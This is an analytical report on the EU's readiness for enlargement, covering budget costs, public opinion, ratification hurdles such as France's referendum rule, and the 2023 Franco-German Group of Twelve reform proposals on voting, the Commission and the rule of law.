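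But the €24 billion that existing members lose helps to pay for Ukraine's share, so the whole budget grows by only €102 billion by the paper's own figures. Existing members would pay in €88 billion more and get back €24 billion less, a loss of €112 billion, or about 0.10% of GDP. This is much closer to Lindner and colleagues' result. If Bruegel used the same method for the nine countries, their cost would fall from 0.17% to about 0.14%.

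Lindner and colleagues also found that Ukraine's entry would not turn any net recipient into a net payer, contrary to the common claim that it would do so for several countries. Bruegel reached the same conclusion for a scenario in which nine countries joined.

The scale of the added farm spending would not be new either. Matthews uses the secretariat's figure for all nine countries, €18.1 billion a year, which is the highest available and equals 34% of present farm spending. In 2020, the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 received 33% as much farm money as the 15 older members.

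None of these figures is a forecast of the actual cost. SUERF's *What will the budgetary costs of the EU’s next enlargement be?* notes that estimates that simply apply the current rules don't account for the EU's ability to change them.

### Making room in the 2028–2034 budget

Governments have paid for poorer entrants in two ways. Before Spain and Portugal joined, they increased the EU's income by raising the limit on contributions linked to value-added tax from 1% to 1.4% of the tax base. Before the 2004 enlargement, they mainly restricted spending. In October 2002, EU leaders decided that pillar 1 would not grow in real terms between 2007 and 2013, even though payments to the new members would rise every year.

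Rubio and colleagues applied the 2002 approach to the next MFF. If all nine applicants joined in 2030, the budget for 2028–2034 would be €1,773 billion, only €34 billion more than if nobody joined. The difference is small partly because existing members' farm money would fall by 15% on average, and partly because the EU would spend €48 billion less on aid to countries preparing for membership.

That study, published in January 2025, predicted that most candidates would join after 2034. The timetable has since accelerated, and Moldova and Ukraine could both join during the next MFF.

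The Commission proposed this MFF in July 2025, at almost €2 trillion. It would merge most farm and cohesion money into a single plan for each country, with payments tied to performance, which the Italian research centre CeSPI calls a major innovation. It would also set aside up to €100 billion for Ukraine above the normal spending limits. The Commission plans to revise the MFF when a country joins, instead of reserving money for new members in advance. This avoids guessing who will join and when, but every government would have to agree to each revision, which would give opponents of an accession another chance to delay it.

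Rubio and colleagues advised against requiring a revision of the multiannual financial framework (MFF) for every accession. Montenegro's accession would cost about €170 million a year, which the EU could cover from unallocated funds. For a larger enlargement, they suggest a special reserve on top of the MFF, which the Council could release by qualified majority. Another option is to shorten the MFF to five years, so that a new one starts closer to the accession date.

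EU leaders want to agree on the multiannual financial framework (MFF) by the end of 2026. In early October they were still far apart on its size and on new sources of revenue, according to *Outlook for the European Council meeting of 15‑16 October 2026* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). A group of governments called the "friends of cohesion" wants to keep regional and farm spending high, which makes it harder to fit spending on new members into a fixed total. On 15 October the European Council (2026) adopted conclusions on the MFF, enlargement and reform.

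### Who pays and who gains

Politicians in net payers, the countries that pay more into the EU budget than they receive, object that their taxpayers would have to cover the cost. In The European Conservative's *Ukraine in the EU?*, the Danish MEP Anders Vistisen says that Ukraine's entry would increase the EU budget by "at least 21% or 24%", or €180 billion. These percentages don't match the amount, since €180 billion is 15% of the present MFF. They are closer to the estimates for farm spending alone, which would grow by 22% to 25%. On Darvas and colleagues' figures, the whole budget would grow by about 8%, and most net payers would contribute roughly an extra €1 for every €1,000 of GDP.

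Countries that receive more from the EU budget than they pay complain that they would lose funds. The Hungarian institute Századvég, in *Costs of the war in Ukraine so far*, expects Hungary to lose 110 billion forints (roughly €300 million) a year in cohesion and farm money. This is plausible, as Bruegel estimates that Hungary would lose about the same amount in cohesion money if nine countries joined.

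Enlargement will also compete with other large bills. According to Lindner and colleagues, repaying the EU's pandemic borrowing could cost €19 billion to €24 billion a year from 2028, at least as much as the seven new members in their study would. Rebuilding Ukraine would cost far more than admitting it, and the EU will face pressure to fund part of the rebuilding whether or not Ukraine joins.

None of these budget estimates includes the economic gains from enlargement. The European Commission's *Communication on pre-enlargement reforms and policy reviews* (2024) credits the 2004 enlargement with raising welfare across the EU and doubling inward foreign investment as a share of GDP by 2012. Comparing investment before and after 2004 cannot show how much of the increase membership caused. Darvas and colleagues cite extensive research finding higher growth and employment in both old and new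 members. They expect similar benefits from Ukraine's accession, since its trade and investment with the EU are low and have room to grow, but only after a stable peace, reconstruction and major reforms.

Existing members' GDP would need to be only 0.25% higher for their extra revenue to match a net cost of 0.10% of GDP, assuming governments collect about 40% of GDP in taxes and social contributions. That revenue would not compensate everyone, however. A Spanish farmer would lose part of a subsidy and might face more competition from Ukrainian grain, while much of the benefit would go to exporters, investors and companies that win contracts in Ukraine. Rubio and colleagues recommend temporary payments for regions that lose cohesion funding, which would have to come from the same budget.

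## Enlargement fatigue and the consent of voters

Public support matters for enlargement because one parliament or one referendum can stop an accession treaty, although the Commission does not include public support among its three components of integration capacity. Since 2005, politicians have often justified caution about new members by citing "enlargement fatigue", the loss of political and public support for admitting more.

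### Ratification and the French rule

Voters in existing member states have had a direct say on enlargement only once, in a French referendum in 1972, according to *The 'Old' and the 'New' Europeans* (Toshkov, Kortenska and colleagues, 2014). French voters approved the entry of the United Kingdom, Ireland, Denmark and Norway with 68.3% in favour (European Commission, *La Constitution européenne*, 2005). Norwegian voters then rejected membership, and did so again in 1994. Apart from the French vote, existing members have ratified accession treaties through their parliaments, and none has ever rejected one.

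Political scientists describe the early decades of European integration as a "permissive consensus", in which most people had no strong views and left it to their governments. Toshkov and colleagues report a shift to "constraining dissensus", in which parties fight over Europe and voters limit what leaders can agree. In April 2016, for instance, 61% of voters in a Dutch referendum rejected an association agreement with Ukraine, which offered much less than membership. The vote was advisory and turnout was only 32%, but the Dutch government did not ratify the agreement until the other EU leaders had declared that it did not make Ukraine a candidate.

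France has gone furthest in giving voters a say. In March 2005 it made referendums compulsory for all later accessions except those of Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia, as Hassin notes. According to American diplomats in Paris, President Chirac wanted the rule to stop worries about enlargement from turning into "no" votes in France's coming referendum on the proposed EU constitution (WikiLeaks, *Cable 05PARIS3668*).

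A constitutional reform in July 2008 added a way round the referendum:

1. The government introduces a bill to ratify the accession treaty.
2. Each house of parliament may vote to avoid a referendum. Both must pass the same motion, each by a three-fifths majority.
3. If they do, the two houses meet together and need another three-fifths majority to approve the treaty.
4. If either house refuses, the president puts the bill to a referendum, where a simple majority decides.

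If all 577 members of the National Assembly voted, 231 of them could force a referendum. France has not yet used either route, because Croatia, the only country to join since, was exempt. Montenegro would probably be the first case.

### How far enlargement explains the votes of 2005

On 29 May 2005, 54.7% of French voters rejected the proposed EU constitution, and three days later 61.6% of Dutch voters did the same. Ten countries had joined the EU a year earlier, and talks with Türkiye were due to begin that autumn. Many politicians concluded that voters had rejected enlargement.

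The Commission surveyed about 2,000 people each in France and the Netherlands within days of each country's referendum on the EU constitution. Among Dutch "no" voters, 6% gave enlargement as a reason and 3% named Türkiye, while in France 3% gave enlargement and 6% named Türkiye, according to EUobserver's *Enlargement played small role in constitution no votes*. At most 9% of "no" voters in either country therefore mentioned enlargement or Türkiye. If all of them had voted "yes", the Dutch result would still have been a clear "no", but the French "no" vote would have fallen to 49.8%. This is an extreme assumption, since some of those voters probably had other reasons too.

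The survey may understate the effect of enlargement, because voters who worried about jobs may have had cheaper workers from the new member states in mind. Among manual workers, 76% voted "no" in France and, according to the European Commission's *The European Constitution* (2005), 78% did in the Netherlands. In a survey the following year, 63% of Europeans expected further enlargement to cause more problems in their country's job market, The Independent reported. Bonomi and Rusconi, in *From EU 'enlargement fatigue' to 'enlargement enthusiasm'?*, write that complaints about the 2004 entrants and fears about the next ones dominated the campaigns. But campaign themes are weaker evidence of voters' motives than voters' own answers. Enlargement probably contributed to both results, but there is little sign that it decided either.

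In Telos, Emerson blamed the leaders instead. He argued that they had oversold useful but marginal changes as a constitution to last 50 years, and that France had called an unnecessary referendum for domestic tactical reasons.

Governments became more cautious about enlargement after the two votes, whatever the voters had meant. In *Is there a trade-off between deepening and widening?*, Ruiz-Jiménez and Torreblanca (2008) describe the "much more conservative policy and mood about enlargement" that followed.

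### Falling support, 2002 to 2014

The best long-run evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey. Respondents say whether they are for or against "enlargement of the EU to include other countries in future years". Earlier versions of the statement began with "further enlargement".

| Survey | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 43% | 45% |
| November 2012 | 38% | 52% |
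| Summer 2022 | 57% | 33% |
| October–November 2025 | 52% | 41% |
| March–April 2026 | 53% | 40% |

Toshkov and colleagues find that in 2002 opponents of enlargement outnumbered supporters only in France and Ireland. By 2008 a majority of people in the 15 older member states opposed further enlargement. The euro crisis had not yet begun, so it cannot have been the original cause of this opposition.

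The entry of Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 is a more likely cause of enlargement fatigue. Until 2010 the Commission could impose safeguard measures if their reforms fell short. Bonomi and Rusconi link growing scepticism to discontent over how badly prepared the two countries were, and to fears about immigration and low wages. The economic crisis probably added to it. After 2010, however, average support across the EU fell mainly because support dropped in the newer member states. People there were hardly tired of paying for enlargement, so many of them may have been losing faith in the EU more generally.

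The averages also don't show changes in who was answering and which countries they had in mind. The figures for 2010 and 2012 include the United Kingdom, where most people were opposed, and exclude Croatia. "Other countries" meant mostly central and eastern Europe in 2002 and Croatia in 2012. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that Poles may think first of Ukraine when they answer, and Austrians of Türkiye.

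In July 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker, the incoming Commission president, told the European Parliament that no country would join during the next five years. No candidate was close to ready, but many observers heard the statement as a suspension of the process, and Bonomi and Rusconi call the political message "devastating". The new Commission also made one commissioner responsible for both enlargement and relations with the EU's neighbours.

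### Support by country and by candidate

Support began to recover in the second half of 2016, after the British vote to leave, and reached a record in 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It has since slipped by four points. These are some of the national results in Eurobarometer (2026):

| Country | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 71% | 19% |
| Lithuania | 70% | 19% |
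| Poland | 62% | 31% |
| Italy | 58% | 37% |
| Netherlands | 51% | 44% |
| Belgium | 48% | 49% |
| Luxembourg | 47% | 49% |
| Germany | 43% | 53% |
| Czechia | 39% | 54% |
| Austria | 38% | 57% |
| France | 35% | 54% |

Because every member state must ratify, the countries at the bottom of this table matter more than the EU average. Opponents outnumber supporters in six countries, though only barely in Belgium and Luxembourg. All but Czechia were also the countries where, in 2008, more people thought the eastern enlargement had weakened the EU than strengthened it. Attitudes there have evidently lasted through a euro crisis, Brexit and a war, though they are not completely fixed. In 2012, only 23% of Austrians were in favour of enlargement and 72% were against.

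Small changes between surveys mean little. Eurobarometer (2026) is based on 26,415 interviews, an average of slightly under 1,000 per country, so a national figure can easily be three points off. French support fell by five points in six months, only just more than chance would normally produce.

Opinion also depends on which country would join. In a 2006 survey, about three-quarters of respondents in the 15 older member states supported Switzerland or Norway "becoming part of the European Union in the future", although neither was applying. Croatia had 46% support, Türkiye 30% and Albania 26%.

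Another survey that year asked about accession once a country met all the EU's conditions, and found more support. The European Commission's *Attitudes towards EU enlargement* (2025) used a similar condition, so the two can be compared:

| Country | In favour, 2006 | In favour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 49% | 48% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 48% | 48% |
| Serbia | 47% | 47% |
| Albania | 41% | 45% |
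| Türkiye | 39% | 37% |

Support for these five countries was almost the same after 19 years, though it may have fallen and recovered in between, and the EU's membership had changed. On this evidence, people are no more tired of enlargement to the Western Balkans than they were two decades ago. The most popular candidates in 2025 were Ukraine, with 52% in favour and 41% against, and Montenegro, with 51% in favour and 38% against.

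The wording of the general question matters too. In the 2025 survey, which let people say they were "somewhat" in favour of further enlargement, 79% of Swedes were at least somewhat in favour. A year later, only 61% were "for" it in the standard survey, and it is unlikely that so many had changed their minds. In 2006, 72% of Europeans agreed that the EU could invite other countries but "should not enlarge too fast". Toshkov and colleagues suggest that people worry less when they have time to get used to the idea. They may be right, but someone who wanted almost no enlargement could also have agreed with the 2006 statement.

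*Europeans see strong benefits from EU membership* reports that, in autumn 2025, 59% approved of making Ukraine a candidate. Candidacy is a weaker commitment than membership, so this figure does not measure support for accession.

### What shapes people's views

Researchers have mostly tested two explanations for attitudes to enlargement, economic interest and identity, and Toshkov and colleagues find evidence for both. People tend to be more negative about the EU if they have low incomes or few skills, expect to lose from enlargement, identify only with their nation, or see immigration as a threat to their culture. Which explanation matters more depends on the candidate. A 2010 study by Dixon found that material interests largely explained attitudes to Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia, while identity better explained opposition to Türkiye.

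The 2025 survey is consistent with this, with support at 67% among people aged 15 to 24 and 51% among those over 55. It was 65% among people who had stayed in education until at least age 20, and 41% among those who had left by 15. Self-interest cannot fully explain support, though, because only 57% of supporters expected to benefit personally. Ukraine would also cost the EU budget far more than any other applicant except perhaps Türkiye, yet it was the most popular candidate in 14 member states.

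People who distrust EU institutions, or who worry about how they would work with more members, are also more likely to oppose enlargement, which brings public opinion close to the original idea of absorption capacity. In 2009, 69% of people in the older member states thought that enlargement had made the EU harder to manage, although the Council had kept up its output of laws. In 2025, 36% were concerned about more complicated decision-making, nearly as many as about uncontrolled migration (40%) or the cost to taxpayers (37%).

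The war seems to have changed how people see the eastern candidates. Bonomi and Rusconi argue that many Europeans came to regard them as "one of us", or at least as sharing an enemy. The effect may be wearing off, as enthusiasm for enlargement and solidarity measures has "cooled markedly since 2022", according to eupinions' *Public Opinion and Member-State Dynamics in Ukraine's EU Accession*.

Few people follow enlargement closely. In 2007 only 12% knew that Croatia was an official candidate, and 5% knew that North Macedonia was. In 2025 two-thirds still felt uninformed about enlargement. Support was 74% among people who felt informed and 49% among the rest. People who feel informed may have been more interested in the EU, and more favourable to it, in the first place, so the Commission might be wrong to take this gap as a case for more publicity.

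People who know little about an issue often take their view from a party they trust. But Toshkov and colleagues cite research finding that voters shape parties' positions on Europe more than parties shape voters'. A study of Germany by Herranz-Surrallés found that leaders appealed to peace and democracy when justifying enlargement at EU level, but talked to the public at home only about costs and benefits.

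### A public mood or an excuse?

Public opinion alone does not explain enlargement fatigue. Croatia completed its accession when opposition was at its highest in the table above, and every member state ratified its treaty. Support rose from 2016, yet in the following years EU leaders repeatedly failed to agree on opening talks with Albania and North Macedonia.

The recent vetoes do not match public opinion well either. Hungary held up Ukraine's talks even though Hungarians favour enlargement by 58% to 37%, and Bulgaria has blocked North Macedonia although more Bulgarians support enlargement than oppose it. The survey question does not name a country, so Hungarians may still oppose Ukraine joining. But neither government could plausibly claim that its voters were tired of enlargement in general.

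Other evidence suggests that governments did not simply invent the mood. Support for enlargement fell in almost every member state between 2002 and 2012, including those whose governments wanted more of it. Support for membership also fell in some of the countries hoping to join. The share of Serbs who thought it would be a good thing dropped from 61% in 2006 to 36% in 2011.

A government may also have reason to fear a minority that feels strongly about enlargement. Bonomi and Rusconi cite a study of parliamentary debates in eight member states, which found that mainstream parties had become more negative about enlargement under pressure from the radical left and right. Croatia was also an easy test, because it was small and French voters had no say in its accession.

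Public support for enlargement declined, but the decline seldom forced leaders into a decision, and they had considerable freedom to choose when to mention it. Hassin had already noted in 2007 that both sides were using the 2005 votes. Supporters of enlargement promised to respect the Union's absorption capacity to calm voters, and opponents used the same promise to create another obstacle for the candidates.

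### Where a treaty could fail

Lojpur and Jović (2026), in *De-risking the EU Accession Debate*, try to identify the countries most likely to reject a treaty with Montenegro or Albania by 2030. They look at public opposition to both candidates, the influence of hostile parties in parliament, and the chance that such parties will gain power. France is the only country with all three problems. They rank Austria and Czechia next and consider the risk in Germany somewhat lower.

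In France, 42% of people oppose Montenegro's accession and 48% oppose Albania's. Opponents outnumber supporters in both cases but are not a majority, so undecided voters would settle a referendum. Their decision might have little to do with Montenegro, since about three-quarters of the French say they know little or nothing about enlargement, and Lojpur and Jović warn that a referendum could become a protest vote.

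The parliamentary route is also uncertain. The far-right Rassemblement National, which has led the polls for the 2027 French presidential election, opposes admitting the Balkan countries and Ukraine. The left-wing La France Insoumise rejects enlargement unless social, tax and environmental rules are harmonised first. With a few allies, the two parties might find the 231 votes needed to force a referendum.

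Lojpur and Jović want the EU to start making its case for enlargement well before any treaty reaches parliament. They cite an estimate that the Western Balkans would cost each EU citizen about €5 a year, which might reassure Austrians, 54% of whom worry about the cost to taxpayers. The same argument would be harder to make for Ukraine. If French leaders secured the votes needed to avoid a referendum, they might save the treaty but confirm the "resentment over being excluded from enlargement decisions" that the American diplomats had noticed in 2005.

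## The 2023 Franco-German report

In January 2023, seven months after Ukraine and Moldova became candidates for membership, the French and German governments asked twelve experts which EU rules needed changing.

Laurence Boone and Anna Lührmann, the junior ministers for Europe in Paris and Berlin, invited academics and think-tank researchers from their two countries to contribute ideas. Costa, Schwarzer and colleagues, who called themselves the Group of Twelve, published *Sailing on High Seas* in September 2023. They presented it to the Europe ministers of all 27 member states, according to CEPS (2023), the think tank where one of the group worked. The German Federal Foreign Office stresses in *Fit for the future?* (2023) that the ministers wanted the ideas to give the debate some momentum and did not want an official government position.

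The twelve worked unpaid for seven months, relied on their own institutes for money and logistics, and consulted officials and experts from other member states and candidate countries. They thanked the two ministers for leaving them completely independent, but they had agreed their mandate with those ministers. It was to work out how to make the EU ready for enlargement, not whether to enlarge. They limited their recommendations to what they considered achievable in 2023, leaving out ideas they thought politically unrealistic, such as EU-wide candidate lists for the European Parliament, which several governments opposed.

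### Two premises

The group's first premise is that admitting new members is a "geostrategic imperative", because the security of both the EU and the candidates depends on it. The second is that the EU is not ready, because its institutions were not designed for up to 37 countries and already struggle to make strategic decisions with 27. The group therefore argues that the EU should reform before the next enlargement or, at the latest, when it happens.

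The Group of Twelve took the first premise from its mandate and defended it only briefly. To support the second, it warned that giving vetoes to as many as ten more states "could cripple the EU into paralysis". Similar forecasts before 2004 proved too pessimistic, but they concerned majority votes, whereas the group worried mainly about vetoes.

Besides preparing for enlargement, the group aimed to improve the EU's capacity to act and to strengthen democracy and the rule of law. It wanted reforms serving those two aims "even if enlargement was substantially delayed". Many of the proposed reforms are therefore meant to improve the EU generally, and the EU could probably admit Montenegro without most of them.

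### Majority voting and its safeguards

The group's largest proposal was to move all remaining policy decisions from unanimity to QMV before the next enlargement. Parliament would become a full co-legislator on them, except in foreign, security and defence policy. "Constitutional" decisions (changing the treaties, admitting members and adapting the institutions) would stay unanimous. Governments could make most of the switch to QMV with passerelle clauses, but these exclude decisions with military implications, so defence would need treaty change.

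If governments could not agree to all this at once, the group suggested three packages:

- **Enlargement and the rule of law.** A qualified majority would approve each negotiating chapter, while the accession treaty would still need everyone. In return, members would accept tougher enforcement of EU values against themselves.
- **Foreign policy and defence.** Majority voting would extend to defence initiatives such as the European Peace Facility, a fund that pays for military aid. Each state would still decide whether to send its own troops.
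- **Tax and the budget.** Majority voting would apply to tax harmonisation and to EU fiscal decisions.

Governments would have to negotiate all three together. A country that dislikes majority voting on tax might accept it in exchange for something it wants on foreign policy, but only if that foreign policy change has not already been agreed. This is sensible bargaining advice, but a deadlock over tax could then hold up the other two.

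The group offered reluctant governments several protections. The first is a "sovereignty safety net", based on a little-used treaty article on foreign policy, Article 31(2). Under that article:

1. A government declares that it opposes a decision for vital reasons of national policy, and states them.
2. The Council does not vote. The EU's foreign-policy chief looks for a solution that the government can accept.
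3. If that fails, the Council may decide by qualified majority to refer the matter to the European Council.
4. The leaders decide by unanimity.

The group considered this a good balance, but a safety net copied closely from the article would restore much of the veto power that majority voting removed. The objecting government stops the vote at step 2 and has a veto again at step 4. It can't obstruct as easily, though, because its leader has to defend the objection in front of the others. For the most sensitive subjects, the group also suggested "unanimity minus one", under which it takes two governments to block a decision. In December 2025, Agence Europe's *26 EU Member States reiterate their support for enlargement process* reported that Hungary alone had stopped the Council from adopting its annual enlargement conclusions, which would have passed under this rule.

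Finally, a state could opt out of a policy area that moved to majority voting. The model was the Lisbon Treaty provision that allowed the United Kingdom to leave a set of police and justice measures after five years. The group wanted opt-outs to cover a whole block of policy, because if states could choose measure by measure, each law would apply to a different set of states. Opt-outs would need treaty change.

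### From 55/65 to 60/60

The group suggested changing the thresholds for a qualified majority from 55% of states and 65% of the population to 60% of each, because smaller countries fear domination by larger ones, which can form a blocking minority much more easily.

Raising the first figure changes the number of states needed:

| Members | States needed to pass, now | States needed to pass, 60/60 | States needed to block by number, now | States needed to block by number, 60/60 |
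|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| 30 | 17 | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| 33 | 19 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 36 | 20 | 22 | 17 | 15 |

Under the suggested rule, the eleven smallest members of today's Union could together block a proposal, although they have only about 7% of the population. In a Union of 30, the thirteen states that joined between 2004 and 2013 could still block one, which they could not under the present rule. In a Union of 36, the 20 post-communist countries would no longer make up the required number of states on their own.

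Lowering the population threshold from 65% to 60% weakens the large members, since opponents would need more than 40% of the population to block a law, up from more than 35%. If Germany, France, Croatia and Lithuania opposed a law and the other 23 members supported it, the supporters would have about 64.5% of the population. The law would fail under the current rule but pass under 60/60. To block a law under 60/60, France and Germany would need two partners about as big as the Netherlands and Belgium, or a larger number of small ones. In a Union of 36, they would need two about as big as Poland and the Netherlands.

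Germany, France and Italy would lose much less if they acted together. They would have about 41% of the population in a Union of 36, so they could still block decisions with any fourth state.

The change would not clearly make it easier to pass laws. A proposal would need support from two more states, whether the Union had 27 members or 36, but from a smaller share of the population, so the effect depends on whether small or large countries object more often. The change was meant to persuade small countries to give up vetoes in other areas, but it looks like a modest incentive. Without its veto, a government that can now stop a tax law alone would need ten allies, instead of twelve under the current thresholds.

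### Parliament and the Council presidency

Parliament has 720 members, and the group wanted to keep it at or below 751 however many states join. The group also wanted a formula to replace bargaining over seats, in which governments find it easier to add seats than to take them from one another.

Parliament's preferred method, the "Cambridge formula", gives each state five seats plus a number proportional to its population, rounded up, to a maximum of 96. With 751 seats and 36 members, and using the same population figures as for the Council earlier, each seat beyond the first five would represent about 930,000 people. Ukraine would get 50 seats and Montenegro six. The nine new members would have about 118 in total, so current members would have to give up almost 90. Poland would fall from 53 to 45 and Italy from 76 to 69. If current members kept all their seats, Parliament would need nearly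 840.

Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months, in teams of three that coordinate their plans. With 36 members, each would wait 18 years between turns, and many officials would not remember the last one. The group proposed teams of five, each covering two and a half years, or half a parliamentary term. Every team could then include at least one large state with an experienced administration, and its members could divide up particular subjects and chair them for longer than six months. The Council could do this by amending its own rules of procedure.

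### The Commission that never shrank

The Commission has one member from each state. Commissioners are supposed to serve the EU as a whole and decide collectively, but the group doubted that this could work with 35 of them. Some would have large portfolios, and others very little to do.

Governments had already agreed more than once that the Commission should have fewer members than the Union had states. At Nice in 2000, they decided to make this change once there were 27 member states. The Lisbon Treaty then set the number of commissioners at two-thirds of the number of member states from November 2014, with a strictly equal rotation, "unless the European Council, acting unanimously, decides to alter this number". Each country, whatever its size, would have gone without a commissioner for one term in three.

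Ireland was the only country to hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, and on 12 June 2008 its voters rejected it by 53.4% to 46.6%. The loss of a permanent Irish commissioner was one of several complaints in the campaign, along with tax, military neutrality and abortion. In December, other EU leaders promised that every state would keep a commissioner if the treaty came into force, and offered assurances on the other three subjects. Irish voters approved the treaty in October 2009 with 67% in favour, and in May 2013 the European Council formally set the number of commissioners equal to the number of member states.

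The leaders gave up a smaller Commission, a reform meant for enlargement, to save the treaty that contained it. They did not have to reopen the text because it allowed them to change the number of commissioners themselves. The reform was also the easiest part of the treaty to give up, because its benefit is spread thinly across the Union, while every government could see exactly what it would lose. The 2013 decision has a review clause but no expiry date, so the two-thirds rule will not return unless leaders act.

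The group put forward two options:

- **Use the two-thirds rule.** It is still in the treaty, so a decision by the European Council is enough. With 27 members there would be 18 commissioners. With 36 there would be 24, only three fewer than now. The group conceded that the political will for this had "declined even further".
- **Create two ranks.** Half the members would be "Lead Commissioners", each paired with an ordinary commissioner on the same portfolio, ideally from a different political family. They might swap roles after two and a half years. Every country would keep a commissioner, but if only the leads could vote, the EU would need treaty change.

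The group expected leaders to refuse the first option. They seem more likely to accept the second, but it would do little for efficiency if every commissioner kept a vote. It is also uncertain how much the college's size matters, because, as the group acknowledged, Commission presidents have kept a college of about 27 working by using vice-presidents to coordinate the other commissioners.

The Commission reopened the question in October 2026. Europa Press' *Bruselas plantea integrar por fases a los países candidatos a la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission saw advantages in a smaller college, with broader portfolios and simpler coordination, but also acknowledged that the present one has direct knowledge of every country. Diplomats thought national governments were unlikely to agree, according to Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc* (2026).

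### Sanctions for breaking the rules

The group discussed the rule of law first, ahead of institutional reform, because many EU policies depend on trust between national courts and administrations. The EU has less leverage over members than over candidates, which the group called the "Copenhagen dilemma".

Under the Article 7 procedure, the leaders can suspend a member's rights only after all the others agree that it has seriously and persistently breached EU values. One ally is enough to protect it, and for several years the Polish and Hungarian governments protected each other. The group proposed three changes:

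1. A four-fifths majority would replace this "unanimity minus one". If the accused state is left out of the count, 21 of the other 26 would have to agree, so it would need six allies instead of one.
2. The Council and the European Council would each have six months to take a position. At present they can leave a case open indefinitely.
3. If they had still not acted five years after the first proposal to use Article 7, and the breaches continued, sanctions would follow automatically. They would increase after ten years, and the Court of Justice would settle any dispute about whether the breaches had ended.

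Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. Under the third change, sanctions would have started in September 2023, the month the group published its proposals. Hungary instead continued to vote. But all the changes need treaty amendments, which the Hungarian government of the time could have refused to ratify.

Withholding money was more promising. Since 2021 the EU has been able to suspend payments to a member whose breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget, but it has to show a sufficiently direct link between the breaches and the budget. The group wanted to drop that requirement and cover systematic breaches of EU values in general, including unfair elections and attacks on media freedom. It also wanted rule-of-law conditions on all future EU funds. To spare citizens, the Commission would recover money from the offending government and redirect it to the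 farmers, towns or students it was meant for.

The treaties do not allow the EU to expel a member. The group hoped that a government without EU funds or a vote might eventually prefer a looser status. That is possible, but such a government would give up access to decisions that still affect it, and Orbán's government showed no sign of wanting to leave.

### A larger and more flexible budget

The group wanted the EU budget to grow both in euros and as a share of GDP. It expected enlargement to add to the costs the EU already faced from Ukraine's reconstruction, the energy transition and repaying pandemic debt. Without more income, the EU would face either higher national contributions or sharp cuts. The group asked for new revenue sources that would also limit tax avoidance, a review of existing spending, and the option of issuing common debt again.

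The report also suggested deciding on spending by majority vote, while keeping unanimity for decisions on revenue. Each new Commission would propose a five-year MFF within six months of taking office, so that voters in a European election could influence the budget. If that failed, smaller groups of states could finance policies together. The group did not estimate what enlargement would cost, so its case for a larger budget rests mostly on the other expenses.

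### Four tiers and a date

The group did not expect every European country to want the same degree of integration, so it described four tiers:

| Tier | Who would belong | What membership would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | EU members willing to go further, as in the euro and the Schengen area of passport-free travel | Extra joint policies, decided and paid for by the participants |
| The EU | All current and future members | EU law and values, with full access to farm and regional funds |
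| Associate members | Perhaps Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom | The single market and the EU court's jurisdiction; a voice but no vote in the Council, and no MEPs or commissioner |
| European Political Community | Almost any European state | Cooperation on security, energy and climate, without binding EU law |

The European Political Community was founded in 2022 as a forum for leaders, and the group wanted to give it stronger institutions and some funding. Associates would pay less into the EU budget than members and receive no farm or regional funds.

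A candidate could see the third tier as a polite refusal of membership. The group insisted that the outer tiers were separate from the accession process and that a country would enter one only by choice. That addresses the concern in principle, but a government that opposes Ukraine's membership would still find it easier to reject it if a respectable alternative were available.

The group's objective was for the EU to be ready for enlargement, and for candidates to meet the conditions for joining, by 2030. It did not promise entry by that date. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, had also proposed 2030 a few weeks earlier. Rather than one large enlargement, the group preferred a "regatta", in which small groups of countries join as they complete the process. To stop countries that join early from blocking their neighbours, their accession treaties could suspend their vote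 on later enlargements for an agreed period.

The report ruled out a fast track for any candidate and required full alignment with EU foreign policy, including sanctions. A country could not join if it was in a lasting military conflict or had a territorial dispute with a member or another candidate. Serbia and Kosovo would therefore have to settle their dispute before either could join. A country in a territorial dispute with any other state could join without the contested territory, which could follow later if its inhabitants agreed. This would allow Ukraine to join after the fighting stopped.

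### How people received it

The ministers who had commissioned the report were polite and fairly noncommittal. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Lührmann called the proposals "both ambitious and pragmatic" and wanted the necessary reforms made during the 2024–29 parliamentary term. She singled out majority voting in foreign policy, which does not need treaty change. Boone said the ideas would "further advance our thinking", in a statement published by CEPS. Neither government adopted the report as its policy.

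In the candidate region, European Western Balkans' *German-French working group proposes reforms to make the EU ready for enlargement* put the 2030 goal in its headline and the conditions in its first paragraph: settled territorial disputes, alignment on foreign policy and no fast track. Readers in Belgrade could reasonably have taken this as a mixed message, because the EU might finally be setting itself a deadline, but the candidates still faced at least as many conditions as before.

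Scholars disagree about the second premise. The *Common Market Law Review* editorial and Lashyn doubted that enlargement had to wait for far-reaching reform. Like the group, the editorial called for stronger enforcement of the rule of law first, but it found the present legal tools sufficient. Duff (2026), however, in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union*, finds the EU "certainly not ready" and expects its institutions to stop functioning under the pressure of enlargement unless governments do much more than make better use of the existing treaties.

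The group had answered some objections in advance. It argued that muddling through again, as the EU had in earlier crises, was too risky, and that people should consider "the cost of non-action". It also argued against leaving reform until after enlargement, because new members would be busy adapting to EU law and the present 27 were no more likely to agree later. It recognised that many reforms could be made without changing the treaties, but still recommended changing them for the sake of legitimacy and coherence, and set out six ways to do so.

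The European Commission has come to see treaty change as less necessary. In May 2026 it described the treaties as in principle "enlargement proof", because the EU can add new members to each institution. It was replying to the European Parliament's resolution *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025), which had raised the composition of the institutions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026), the Commission repeated in October that the EU could accommodate more members under the existing treaties and the accession treaties. The treaties can provide the extra seats, but the group's complaint was that a Commission or Council with a seat for every country might make few decisions.

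### What governments had adopted by December 2026

Governments have adopted none of the group's main institutional reforms. They have moved furthest on the proposals that a crisis or the candidates' own progress made hard to avoid.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Majority voting on all policy decisions | Not adopted |
| Majority voting within accession talks | Proposed by the Commission, not adopted |
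| 60/60 majority and new opt-outs | Not adopted |
| At most 751 MEPs | Already met with 720, but no permanent seat formula |
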